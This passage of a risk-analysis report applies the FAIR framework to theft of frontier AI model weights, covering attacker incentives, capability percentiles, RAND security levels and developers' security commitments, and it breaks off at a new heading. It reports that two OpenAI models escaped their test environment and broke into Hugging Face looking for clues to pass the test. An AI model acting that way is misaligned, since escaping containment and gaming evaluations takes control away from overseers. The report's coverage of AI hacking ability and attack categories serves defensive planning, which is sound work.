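| As the attacker sees it | Criminal group | Rival company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a copy | $10 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Cost of effort | $1 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Chance of being caught | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Cost of punishment | $5 million | $500 million | $100 million |
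| Expected gain | −$1 million | −$135 million | +$270 million |

The criminal group loses money here because it has to find a buyer or collect a ransom, and most break-ins fail. But if the group comes across the weights while inside the network for another reason, and copying them costs $50,000 more with a 50% chance of success, the expected gain is about $4.5 million. Criminals may therefore be unlikely to set out to steal weights but quite likely to take them if they come across them.

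Punishment matters most for the rival company. It has shareholders, customers and assets that a court can reach, and if it sells a service based on stolen weights, investigators can examine that service. With these figures, theft pays only if the company puts its chance of being caught below 3%. The obvious alternative is distillation. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Chinese companies that distil US models on an industrial scale develop their own models much faster and more cheaply. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions against Chinese companies whose distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property. This threat could encourage weight theft, because a company that expects the same punishment for distilling a model as for stealing it has less reason to stop at distillation.

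A state has the most to gain and spends little extra on each operation. RAND explains that using an attack costs a state less than developing one, because states maintain tools and access that serve many operations. Estimating a state's effort from the market price of a software exploit would therefore make the attack look more expensive than it is.

### Is a state almost certain to try?

The first reason to put the probability of action close to one is the models' value to an attacker. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not claim that anyone had used them against China. But an intelligence service whose chief considers these models dangerous has a defensive reason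 to want a copy, because it could use one to find flaws in its own country's systems before attackers do.

States also run enough cyber operations that they could target the few companies that train frontier models. RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a remark by an FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. These figures reflect general capacity and do not establish that any state has made AI developers a priority. Punishment, such as sanctions and public accusations, falls mostly on companies and individuals, and the government behind them can deny involvement.

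However, a state can get much of the benefit of stolen weights more easily by distilling a model, hiring people who know how to build one, downloading models whose developers publish the weights, or using the original model. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* (2026) describes Anthropic's report of a China-based defence researcher who used Claude to write about 16 software modules for electronic warfare and attacks on air defences. Anthropic linked the account to Chinese research institutions, including a military academy, but did not say outright that the Chinese military had used Claude.

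A state with good substitutes gains only the value the real weights add beyond them, so its expected gain from theft depends mainly on how close the substitutes come to the original. In the illustrative table, the state values a copy at $1 billion. If substitutes already provide 80% of that value, a theft adds $200 million, and the expected gain drops from $270 million to $30 million. On average, the state breaks even at 90% and loses $15 million at 95%.

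The substitutes for theft have two limits. First, a US company can see the work of a state that relies on its service and can cut off the state's access, as the defence researcher's case illustrates. Second, some models are not on general sale. Anthropic initially gave Mythos to a small group of organisations, so an ordinary customer account would not have been enough to distil it. A state's motive for theft is likely to be strongest for models that the developer withholds.

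The analyst also has to estimate the chance that at least one state in the threat community will try, which is higher than the chance that a particular state will. If five capable states each have a 40% chance of trying during a model's useful life, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 92%. The true figure is probably lower, because all five would be considering the same benefits of theft and the same alternatives to it.

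A probability close to one seems reasonable for at least one state operation at ordinary priority (OC4) against a leading model that its developer withholds. A probability that high is much harder to defend for one of the rare top-priority operations (OC5), or for an attempt on a model that anyone can buy access to and that free models nearly match.

### Public evidence of attempts

Attackers have stolen AI models from companies that use AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) covered attacks on AI assets as well as misuse of AI tools. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Google's analysts found several extortion operations in the second quarter of 2026 in which criminals stole AI models, prompts, source code and research, and threatened to publish them. The victims were in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, and media and entertainment.

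ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* (2026), a Japanese account of the same research, gives two examples. A healthcare organisation lost its own AI models along with company data and drug research. A company that generates media with AI lost source code, prompts, model scripts and secrets. The healthcare case is closest to weights theft, since stolen models would normally include their weights. But the thieves took other data too, which fits opportunistic theft better than a targeted attempt to steal weights. Neither victim is a frontier developer, so the cases support only a rough estimate of how often attackers try to steal a frontier developer's weights.

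Evidence about state attackers suggests that they target AI research. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a Chinese state group, UNC6508, targeted AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. This shows a state seeking AI knowledge, though not the weights of a frontier model. In a passage quoted by CNN, Google's analysts name model weights among "high-value targets for espionage, extortion, and resource theft". That is a general judgement from a company that sells security services, and an analyst cannot use it to estimate the number of attempts.

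Developers have published much more about distillation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven China-based laboratories of attacks over eight months. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly three million a day from over 3,500 accounts. ITmedia describes a campaign against Google's models that used more than 100 million prompts. CNN reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected similar accusations from the US government as an attack on China's AI industry. Even if every accusation is correct, these campaigns tried to reproduce the models' abilities from their answers, so they belong in the distillation scenario and don't count as attempts to copy weights.

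Anthropic's threat report also describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets. This was misuse of AI, and Anthropic's own weights were not the target. An analyst who counted every incident in such reports as an attack on the developer would greatly overstate TEF.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. According to the Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well they could combine software flaws into an attack. They escaped their test environment and targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold clues to passing the test, not because they were after weights. In FAIR terms, OpenAI's models made contact with a company that stores millions of models, but took no known action against the weights. The incident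 is better evidence that AI agents can make contact than that they will try to steal weights.

### Attempts that never become public

An attempt enters the public count only if the developer detects it, works out what the attacker wanted and discloses it. If developers detected 40% of state campaigns, recognised the aim in half of those and disclosed 20% of the ones they recognised, 4% of campaigns would become public. Each known case would then represent about 25 campaigns.

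The share is much higher for other attackers. An extortionist contacts the victim to demand money. Distillers send their requests to the developer's own servers, and the developer has a commercial interest in exposing them. The public record contains a lot of extortion and distillation partly because both are easy to see. An analyst should correct each threat community's count separately, since a single correction would make the counts too high for visible attackers and leave them too low for hidden ones.

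If defenders expel an intruder from the email system in the first week, even the developer may never learn whether the target was weights, research secrets or customer data. The analyst can count such an intrusion as a fraction of an attempt, equal to the probability that it was aimed at the weights. Four intrusions with a 25% probability each add one attempt to the expected total.

### What the absence of known thefts can tell an analyst

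This correction fails when no theft is known, because zero divided by any detection rate is still zero. The analyst can instead ask how likely the developer would be to discover no thefts under different rates of theft. Suppose the analyst initially considers 0.1 thefts a year and one theft a year equally likely, and the developer then discovers none in three years.

| Share of thefts discovered | Chance of a clean record at 0.1 a year | Chance of a clean record at 1 a year | Belief in the lower rate afterwards |
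|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93% | 47% | 66% |
| 75% | 80% | 11% | 88% |

The updated probability of the lower rate is the chance of a clean record at that rate divided by the sum of the chances at both rates. With poor detection, three clean years raise this probability from 50% to only 66%.

Other developers' records add less evidence than their number suggests. If five similar developers each go three years without a publicly known theft, they have 15 years of combined experience. But if only 5% of thefts would become public, their record is only as strong as that of one developer that would discover 25% of thefts of its weights and finds none in three years, since 15 × 0.05 equals 3 × 0.25.

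An analyst also can't learn much about TEF from a clean record alone. A rate of 0.1 thefts a year could mean one campaign every three years with a 30% chance of success, or ten campaigns a year, each with a 1% chance. The analyst needs evidence of failed attempts to tell these apart.

Searching for intruders gives better evidence than waiting for signs of them. If an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that an intruder is in the network, and a search that would find 60% of intruders finds nothing, the chance falls to about 15%. If the suspected intruder is a state that could evade nine searches in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 28%.

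## Threat capability, or how strong the attackers are

Threat capability (TCap) is the probable force that an attacker can apply against an asset. The Open Group breaks that force into time, resources and technological capability. In an attempt to steal model weights, time might be the months that intruders can spend inside a network, resources might be the people and money behind them, and technological capability might be their knowledge of software flaws that the developer doesn't know about. Threat competence is a separate measure of what a thief can do with the weights afterwards, and it affects loss magnitude. A hacker who copies the weights but has no chips to run them has high capability and low competence.

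The word "probable" matters for states, because an intelligence service may put much less force into an operation than it could. The analyst should estimate the force behind the operation in the scenario, and RAND's tiers already describe that force.

### Whom the percentile ranks

FAIR states TCap as a percentile, but the texts differ on the group in which an attacker is ranked. O-RT's summary table ranks an attacker within a threat community, while O-RA ranks the attacker among all "potential attackers". The FAIR Institute also ranks attackers within the whole population, so one community might occupy the 50th to 75th percentiles. Elsewhere, O-RT is inconsistent with its own table. It compares a password that resists 80% of attackers in general with a community at about the 90th percentile, which makes sense only if the ranking covers all attackers.

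As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 10,000 active groups, made up of 9,000 amateurs and opportunists, 900 criminal groups and 100 state services. Every criminal group is stronger than every amateur or opportunist, and every state service is stronger than every criminal group. The developer's controls stop the weakest 9,500, so their resistance strength (RS) is 95 when measured against all attackers.

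| Threat community | Percentiles among all attackers | RS within the community | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs and opportunists | 0 to 90 | 100 | 0% |
| Criminal groups | 90 to 99 | 56 | 44% |
| State services | 99 to 100 | 0 | 100% |

Either ranking gives these vulnerabilities if the analyst uses it for both TCap and RS, but mixing the two gives wrong results. An analyst who takes the RS of 95 from a general assessment but ranks attackers within their own community would give every community a TCap range of 0 to 100. Vulnerability would then be 5% for all of them, including the state services that always succeed.

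Ranking everyone together is probably the better default, because the analyst can then use a single RS figure in every scenario. But the figure still depends on who counts as an attacker. If the analyst adds 90,000 amateur groups to a population of 10,000, and the same controls stop all of them, the controls now stop 99,500 groups out of 100,000. RS rises from 95 to 99.5 with no change in security. The analyst should therefore record the assumed population with the estimate.

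### Placing the five tiers on the scale

RAND describes its five tiers of operational capacity by staff, budget and time, so an analyst who wants percentiles has to guess how many groups can carry out each kind of operation. The table below divides the same 10,000 groups by tier. The counts are invented, and the budgets are RAND's approximate ceilings.

| Tier | Groups | Percentiles | Budget of one operation, at most |
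|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 6,000 | 0 to 60 | $1,000 |
| OC2 | 3,000 | 60 to 90 | $10,000 |
| OC3 | 900 | 90 to 99 | $1 million |
| OC4 | 95 | 99 to 99.95 | $10 million |
| OC5 | 5 | 99.95 to 100 | $1 billion |

Public spending figures suggest that the top group is small, because few governments could afford an OC5 operation against a single target. RAND cites a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million. An OC5 operation that cost $1 billion over four years would take up about 7% of the US figure each year, but 31% to 63% of the North Korean one.

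An analyst might reasonably describe top state attackers as "98th to 100th percentile". In this population that range covers 200 groups, of which 100 are criminal groups in OC3 and only five belong to OC5. A simulation that draws evenly from the range picks one of those five once in 40 draws on average. According to the FAIR Institute, some analysts wrongly think FAIR requires a PERT distribution, a curve built from a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. With its peak at 99.5, that curve lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If the controls stop everyone except the five OC5 groups, the analyst would report a vulnerability of 2.5% with even draws or 0.6% with PERT, even though an OC5 attacker would always get in.

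Narrowing the range to 99.95 to 100 solves the arithmetic problem, but nobody knows the number or strength of the world's hacking groups well enough to estimate hundredths of a percentile. The Open Group tells analysts not to present more precision than their data support.

A further problem is that a percentile cannot exceed 100, so an analyst who is unsure how strong a state service is can widen its range only downwards. Suppose RS is 98 and the analyst widens the service's range from 99–100 to 95–100. If values are drawn evenly from the range, vulnerability falls from 100% to 40%, although the analyst has no new evidence that the attacker is weaker.

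### What a rank leaves out

A percentile rank gives the order of attackers but doesn't show how far apart they are. In the table, the step from OC4 to OC5 multiplies the budget by 100 but moves an attacker by less than one percentile point. A group can climb 50 points within OC1 without ever having a budget above $1,000. If the strongest service in the world doubled its staff, its percentile would stay the same. The Open Group acknowledges that information security has no scale of force as well defined as the pounds per square inch used for rope strength.

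TCap also depends on the method of attack, because an attacker may be highly skilled with one method and unskilled with another, as The Open Group notes in O-RA. For example, an analyst might place an engineer with legitimate access to the weights but little hacking experience at the 98th percentile for misusing that access and the 30th for exploiting software flaws. If RS is 80 for both methods, the engineer succeeds by misusing access. An analyst who averaged the two ranks would get 64 and wrongly conclude that the theft fails.

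The same applies to organisations. A criminal group may be good at exploiting unpatched software but unable to place a recruit in a developer's research team. A state service may be able to do both, and to tamper with a supplier's product as well. RAND therefore had experts rate each of its 38 ways of attacking weights separately for each tier. They judged eight likely to be infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Security measures against those eight matter only if the developer expects OC4 or OC5 attackers.

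The experts agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary hacking than about supply chain attacks, physical break-ins and the recruitment of insiders. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident when estimating a criminal group's ability to exploit software, but should be much less confident when estimating a state's ability to compromise a supplier.

ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* covers the latest annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In that report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote access service. The figure covers only detected incidents, so it describes the methods of criminals better than those of spies.

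### The strongest attacker and the likely attacker

The Open Group warns in O-RT against basing TCap on the most capable attacker. Members of a threat community differ in strength, and the strongest one may be very unlikely to be behind a given attack. Risk depends on what is probable, and an analyst who considers only the worst case is assessing what is possible. The warning is sound for most assets. For example, a company that assumed every phishing message came from a top intelligence service would waste its security budget.

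Model weights may be an exception, because the strongest groups have the most reason to want them. Suppose that, of the 200 groups in the 98th to 100th percentiles, the five strongest each have a 40% chance of trying to steal a particular model's weights in a year, and the other 195 each have a 1% chance. The five would make an average of 2 attempts a year and the others 1.95, so 2.5% of the groups would make 51% of the attempts. The TCap range should therefore reflect who makes the attempts. This is consistent with O-RA, where the most likely value is the skill of the most likely attacker.

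But RAND notes that top-priority operations are rare, so a likely attempt on a leading model might come from one of the five strongest services working at OC4 strength. The disagreement is about whether a government has made the developer a top priority, which outsiders can seldom know. That is a good reason to keep OC5 in its own scenario, with a much lower frequency than OC4.

An estimate of threat capability based on known attacks is probably too low for states. RAND points out that states have developed new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them, and assumes that some methods remain unknown to security experts.

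### What AI adds to an attacker

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking ability of advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), those two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger security controls, where AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. They solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

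AISI's cyber range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, which makes it closer to an AI developer than most tests. The models started with a network connection but no login, and had to obtain the scrambled form of the password that controls the research division's Windows systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The $1,000 that RAND allows an OC1 operation would pay for five runs with GPT-6.2 Astra.

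These results don't mean that an amateur can now steal model weights. Help Net Security lists several ways in which AISI's test was easier than a real attack:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse.
- Automated software protected the computers, but no security team was watching or responding.
- AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, for technical reasons.
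- A router error let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The missing security team matters most for weights, because a thief also has to move about a terabyte out of the network unnoticed, and the test did not include that step. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, though the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers its results "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. More money, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all improve them.

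*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, also found a large gain. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware in 63% of easy challenges and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top category, "Elite". If those challenges resemble the work of the best state teams, AI has so far done more to bring ordinary attackers closer to skilled ones than to replace the top specialists.

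An attacker also needs access to a model that will help. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, reports OpenAI's response that AISI tested a pre-release version of its new model and that the public version has stricter safeguards. But attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. AISI found that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the gap holds, attackers could download an equally capable model between March and June 2027. A thief who stole the weights of a closed model like Astra would not have to wait, and could use it for the next theft.

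### When attackers improve but their ranks do not

If AI made every attacker stronger by the same proportion, their ranking would not change, so neither would their TCap percentiles. An analyst who checked only TCap would see no change in risk. The change would appear in resistance strength, because controls that used to stop a given attacker may no longer do so.

AI may help weaker attackers more, since they have more to gain from a tool that replaces expertise. In its assessment of the threat to 2025, NCSC expected AI's impact on cyber threats to be uneven. In its later assessment of the period to 2027, NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would give intrusion capability to a wider range of state and non-state attackers. The table below applies both possibilities to the invented population of 10,000 groups. In the second column of figures, everyone improves equally and the controls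 now stop 8,000 groups. In the third, AI raises OC2 groups to the same spread of strength as OC3 and leaves the others unchanged.

| | Before | Everyone improves equally | Only OC2 improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups the controls stop | 9,500 | 8,000 | 8,167 |
| Resistance strength | 95 | 80 | 82 |
| Vulnerability to OC2 | 0% | 33% | 44% |
| Vulnerability to OC3 | 44% | 100% | 44% |

Whether everyone improves or only OC2 does, an analyst who kept the old percentiles and RS of 95 would still report 0% for OC2 and 44% for OC3, and at least one of those figures would be wrong. When everyone improves, the analyst has to lower RS. When only OC2 improves, the analyst also has to change its TCap range from 60–90 to 60–99, because its groups now share the percentiles above 90 with OC3.

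A range test such as Zero Energy is more useful for estimating RS than TCap, because it provides direct evidence of whether a particular set of controls holds but cannot rank a model among the world's attackers. A developer whose research network resembles the simulated one could immediately lower its RS estimate for those controls, then account separately for the resistance its security team adds.

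According to TRT Haber, NCSC says that cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date. Later ones may soon be out of date too. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. If it doubles every five months, task length grows more than fivefold in a year. Task length is only a rough guide to an attacker's strength, but at that pace an annual review of resistance strength seems too slow, particularly for a model that stays valuable for 18 months.

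## Resistance strength and vulnerability, or how often an attempt succeeds

The Open Group explains resistance strength (RS), the percentile of attackers that controls should stop, by comparing a control to a rope. A rope's rating in pounds per square inch (PSI) depends on how the manufacturer designed and built it, so a rope rated at 500 PSI keeps that rating whether it holds 10 pounds or 2,000. The chance that the rope breaks, which corresponds to vulnerability, also depends on the weight.

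Security controls have no unit of strength like PSI, so The Open Group rates them against a ranking of attackers. In its example, the RS of a password of eight mixed characters is the percentage of all attackers who could not crack it. That percentage falls when attackers get faster computers, even if the password stays the same, whereas a rope's rating does not change when people hang heavier weights on it.

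A strength rating also applies to only one kind of force. Tensile strength is irrelevant if someone sets fire to the rope, and anti-virus software doesn't stop an employee from committing fraud through the payment system. Encrypting stored weights gives little protection against an engineer whose job requires the decrypted copy.

RAND recommends one control on model weights whose strength can be measured in physical units: hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. At one megabit per second, a terabyte takes about 93 days to get out, however skilled the thief is. This is similar to a rope's load rating, but it applies only to theft over the network, and someone who walks out with a drive avoids it. The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them very useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective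 and very disruptive.

### Two ways to estimate vulnerability

According to The Open Group, dividing successful attempts by all attempts gives the same vulnerability as calculating how often TCap exceeds RS.

Estimating vulnerability by dividing successes by attempts requires a long record. If one criminal campaign in nine succeeds, a developer that has faced five campaigns still has a 55% chance of having suffered no theft, and after 20 campaigns the chance is 9%. The analyst also has to know which intrusions were aimed at the weights. Fake weight files can help, because staff have no reason to open them and an intruder who does so reveals an interest in weights. Anthropic's (2026) history of its Responsible Scaling Policy lists fake weights among the security measures the company planned in October 2024.

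Comparing TCap with RS needs no record of attempts. Take criminals who mostly look for easy opportunities, with a TCap spread evenly between the 60th and 90th percentiles, and controls with an RS spread evenly between 80 and 95 (all invented figures). A criminal can succeed only if three things are true:

- TCap is above 80, which has a probability of 10/30, or 1/3.
- RS is below 90, which has a probability of 10/15, or 2/3.
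- TCap is higher than RS when both lie between 80 and 90, which has a probability of 1/2.

Vulnerability = 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/9, or about 11%

A Monte Carlo simulation would give nearly the same figure. An analyst who compared only the midpoints, a TCap of 75 and an RS of 87.5, would conclude that the criminals always fail.

The result depends more on the bottom of the RS range than on the top.

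| RS range | Vulnerability to criminals between 60 and 90 |
|---|---|
| 80 to 95 | 11% |
| 80 to 100 | 8% |
| 85 to 95 | 4% |
| 75 to 95 | 19% |

Raising the top of the resistance strength range by five points cuts vulnerability by about a quarter, while raising the bottom by five points cuts it by more than half. The analyst therefore gains more from estimating how weak the controls might be than how strong.

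The 11% is an average over possible values of RS, so it is usable for a single campaign but unreliable for a series of campaigns against the same defences. The Open Group explains in O-RA that the chance of success varies partly because similar assets have unequal protection, as when some bank customers choose stronger passwords than others. But a model's weights sit behind one set of defences, so the RS range mostly reflects what the analyst doesn't know about them. If the true RS is 82, these criminals succeed 27% of the time, and if it is 92 they never succeed.

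### Many routes to the same weights

O-RT defines resistance strength in terms of the strength of a control, but a thief can choose among many routes, which are protected by different controls. RAND lists 38 types of attack on model weights, grouped into nine categories.

| Category | Types of attack | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Making the developer's machines carry out the attacker's commands |
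| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Using someone else's login |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Defeating the system that checks who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a copy or an entrance with weaker protection |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacking machine learning software, or learning from the model's answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, or reaching machines with no outside connection |
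| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Reaching the hardware itself, by means that range up to a military takeover |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through suppliers of equipment, software or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Recruiting, pressuring or planting people |

RAND's feasibility scores, which run from 1 to 5, can help an analyst decide which types of attack to include in a scenario. An analysis of criminals, for example, can leave out the eight types that are probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5. But the analyst can't use the scores as vulnerabilities for a frontier developer, because RAND's experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic protection. A developer with better security should be harder to attack than that company.

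RAND notes that attacks from separate categories can often be independent paths to the weights, and that extra security in one category doesn't make up for gaps in another. Suppose a developer has an RS of 95 against software attacks, 90 against attacks through suppliers and 70 against the recruitment of staff. An attacker at the 80th percentile for all three can succeed by recruiting staff. The average RS of 85 would wrongly suggest that the attacker fails, and raising the RS against software attacks to 99 wouldn't stop this attacker. If the attacker is better at some methods than others, the analyst has to compare TCap and RS separately for each route.

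The same effect appears when the analyst works with probabilities. In a hypothetical case, a campaign has a 30% chance of success through its best category and a 2% chance through each of the other eight. If the chances are independent and the attacker tries all nine, the campaign has about a 40% chance of success.

| Change to the defences | Vulnerability |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Close the eight stronger routes completely | 30% |
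| Halve the chance of success through the weakest route | 28% |

Halving the weakest route's chance of success does slightly more than closing the other eight, and is probably much cheaper.

The analyst could also give each route its own scenario, as The Open Group advises when attackers use different routes. One campaign would then appear in nine scenarios, and adding up the nine chances of success would give 46%, which is too high because it counts a campaign twice if it could have succeeded by two routes. For weights theft, it seems simpler to keep one scenario per threat community and combine the routes within it.

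### Several layers on one route

A lab can also layer its controls so that a thief has to get past all of them. RAND recommends two independent layers of security against its third tier of attackers (OC3), four against OC4 and eight against OC5. The benefit depends on whether the layers really are independent. If each of two layers lets 30% of attackers through, only 9% get past both when the layers are independent, but as many as 30% do when the same attackers can defeat both.

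| Layers | Attackers who get through if the same 30% can beat every layer | Attackers who get through if the layers are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 9% |
| 4 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 30% | 0.007% |

FAIR's percentile comparison corresponds to the middle column. An attacker at the 75th percentile beats a control with an RS of 70, and beats four such controls as easily as one. An analyst who gives each layer its own RS and takes the highest therefore misses most of the value of having several layers. Multiplying the chances of beating each layer overstates that value, because one stolen administrator account might open several layers at once. The true figure lies between the two columns. The analyst should estimate a single RS for the combined layers, after checking which of them could fail for the same reason.

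### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers that a system at each level can withstand.

| Level | RAND's definition of the system | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" | Standard commercial security products and cloud services |
| SL2 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" | Industry best practice throughout, with weights kept only on servers |
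| SL3 | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" | Fewer people with access, and software that makes copying weights difficult |
| SL4 | "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and encryption that protects weights while in use |
| SL5 | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the highest-priority operations that the strongest hacking institutions run | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those serving customers |

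A security level sets only a loose limit on vulnerability. "Most" in the definitions means more than half, so an OC4 operation against an SL4 system should succeed less than half the time. Vulnerabilities of 1% and 49% both fit that definition. If a developer faces one such operation every two years, 1% implies a theft every 200 years on average, and 49% implies one about every four years. The word "likely" also allows for some chance that the system does not meet the definition. RAND gives no time period or number of attempts, although it estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year across all their targets.

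Each level also combines a goal with a benchmark, a list of measures that RAND and its experts estimated to be the minimum for reaching the goal. A developer can implement the whole SL3 list without establishing that it would stop a crime syndicate. The experts mostly agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about basic questions at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle for an OC5 operation. If an analyst asked them how often an OC5 operation would succeed against the SL3 measures, their answers could range from near 0% to near 100%.

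RAND's 2026 study of research secrets, which extends the framework, describes it as a way to work out what protection an organisation would probably need if it wanted to secure a given secret against a given attacker. That is useful for planning, but a FAIR analysis requires an estimate of how often the protection fails.

One contributor to an online forum did put numbers on SL5, taking it to mean that a top-priority effort by a state would fail 80 to 90% of the time over two years. The chance of theft over two years would then be 10 to 20%. Converting this to a yearly rate gives:

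−ln(0.9) / 2 ≈ 0.05 and −ln(0.8) / 2 ≈ 0.11 thefts a year

The chance of theft over the 18 months for which a model might stay valuable would be about 8 to 15%. These rates apply only while a state is making such an effort, so they are not the developer's loss event frequency (LEF). If the effort is treated as a single two-year campaign, the 10 to 20% is the vulnerability. The figures also imply stronger security than RAND's definition requires, which is only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops most such operations. Another contributor replied that nobody could protect a file in use that well against an effort on this scale.

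In 2024, RAND judged SL5 protection "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of what it would take, from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants AI developers to be able to reach the level by 2028 or 2029. In the draft, the weights sit in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and a physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft even if other measures fail. The draft leaves open whether private companies can vet staff thoroughly enough, and whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against states. It also notes that the security features of commercial AI chips don't cover physical attacks.

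*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that private companies can't reach SL5 without government help, partly because each extra layer costs much more than the last while much of the benefit goes to society. An analyst should therefore assume for now that no developer has SL5 protection. No public evidence supports a low estimate of vulnerability to OC5, though lacking SL5 protection doesn't make it 100%.

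### Which attackers developers claim to resist

Some developers commit to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment on security, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic is in the first group. Its policy in force at the time, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), required models that needed the company's ASL-3 Security Standard to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and listed the attackers this referred to.

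| Attacker | Covered by Anthropic's 2025 standard? |
|---|---|
| Criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, hacktivists and terrorists | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| Employees | Yes, except sophisticated insiders |
| Insiders working under a state's influence | No |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| State operations using novel methods against a chosen target | No |

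In May 2025, Anthropic widened the standard's exclusion for insiders from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to two larger groups, sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. An analyst could use the policy as weak evidence of resistance to an ordinary disgruntled employee, but not of resistance to an engineer who knows the security system well. Anthropic makes no claim in the policy about attackers outside the standard's scope, so the analyst has to estimate RS for them from other evidence.

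Even for the attackers the policy covers, "highly protected" is not quantified, so it could mean a vulnerability of 1% per campaign or 15%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises the policy on similar grounds and argues that Anthropic should set a quantitative threshold for its security measures to meet.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the latest version listed on its page, 3.3, took effect in May. Security goals are now in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic describes them as public goals that it will grade itself against, "not hard commitments". ASL-3 remains in use, since Anthropic's February 2026 risk report discusses weight security as part of the protections for ASL-3 models. The analyst needs to know a company's current resistance, and a goal describes only the resistance it hopes to have.

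The company's own assessment was also changing. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, points out that the policy has no threat model for offensive hacking by AI, but it identifies AI hacking ability as the biggest driver of change in the August report, including in the report's appendix on weight security.

AI developers are badly placed to judge their own resistance to attacks by states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that they lack the classified threat intelligence that governments have. A security team may know its own controls in detail but not which of them a foreign intelligence service can already defeat.

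### What outsiders estimate

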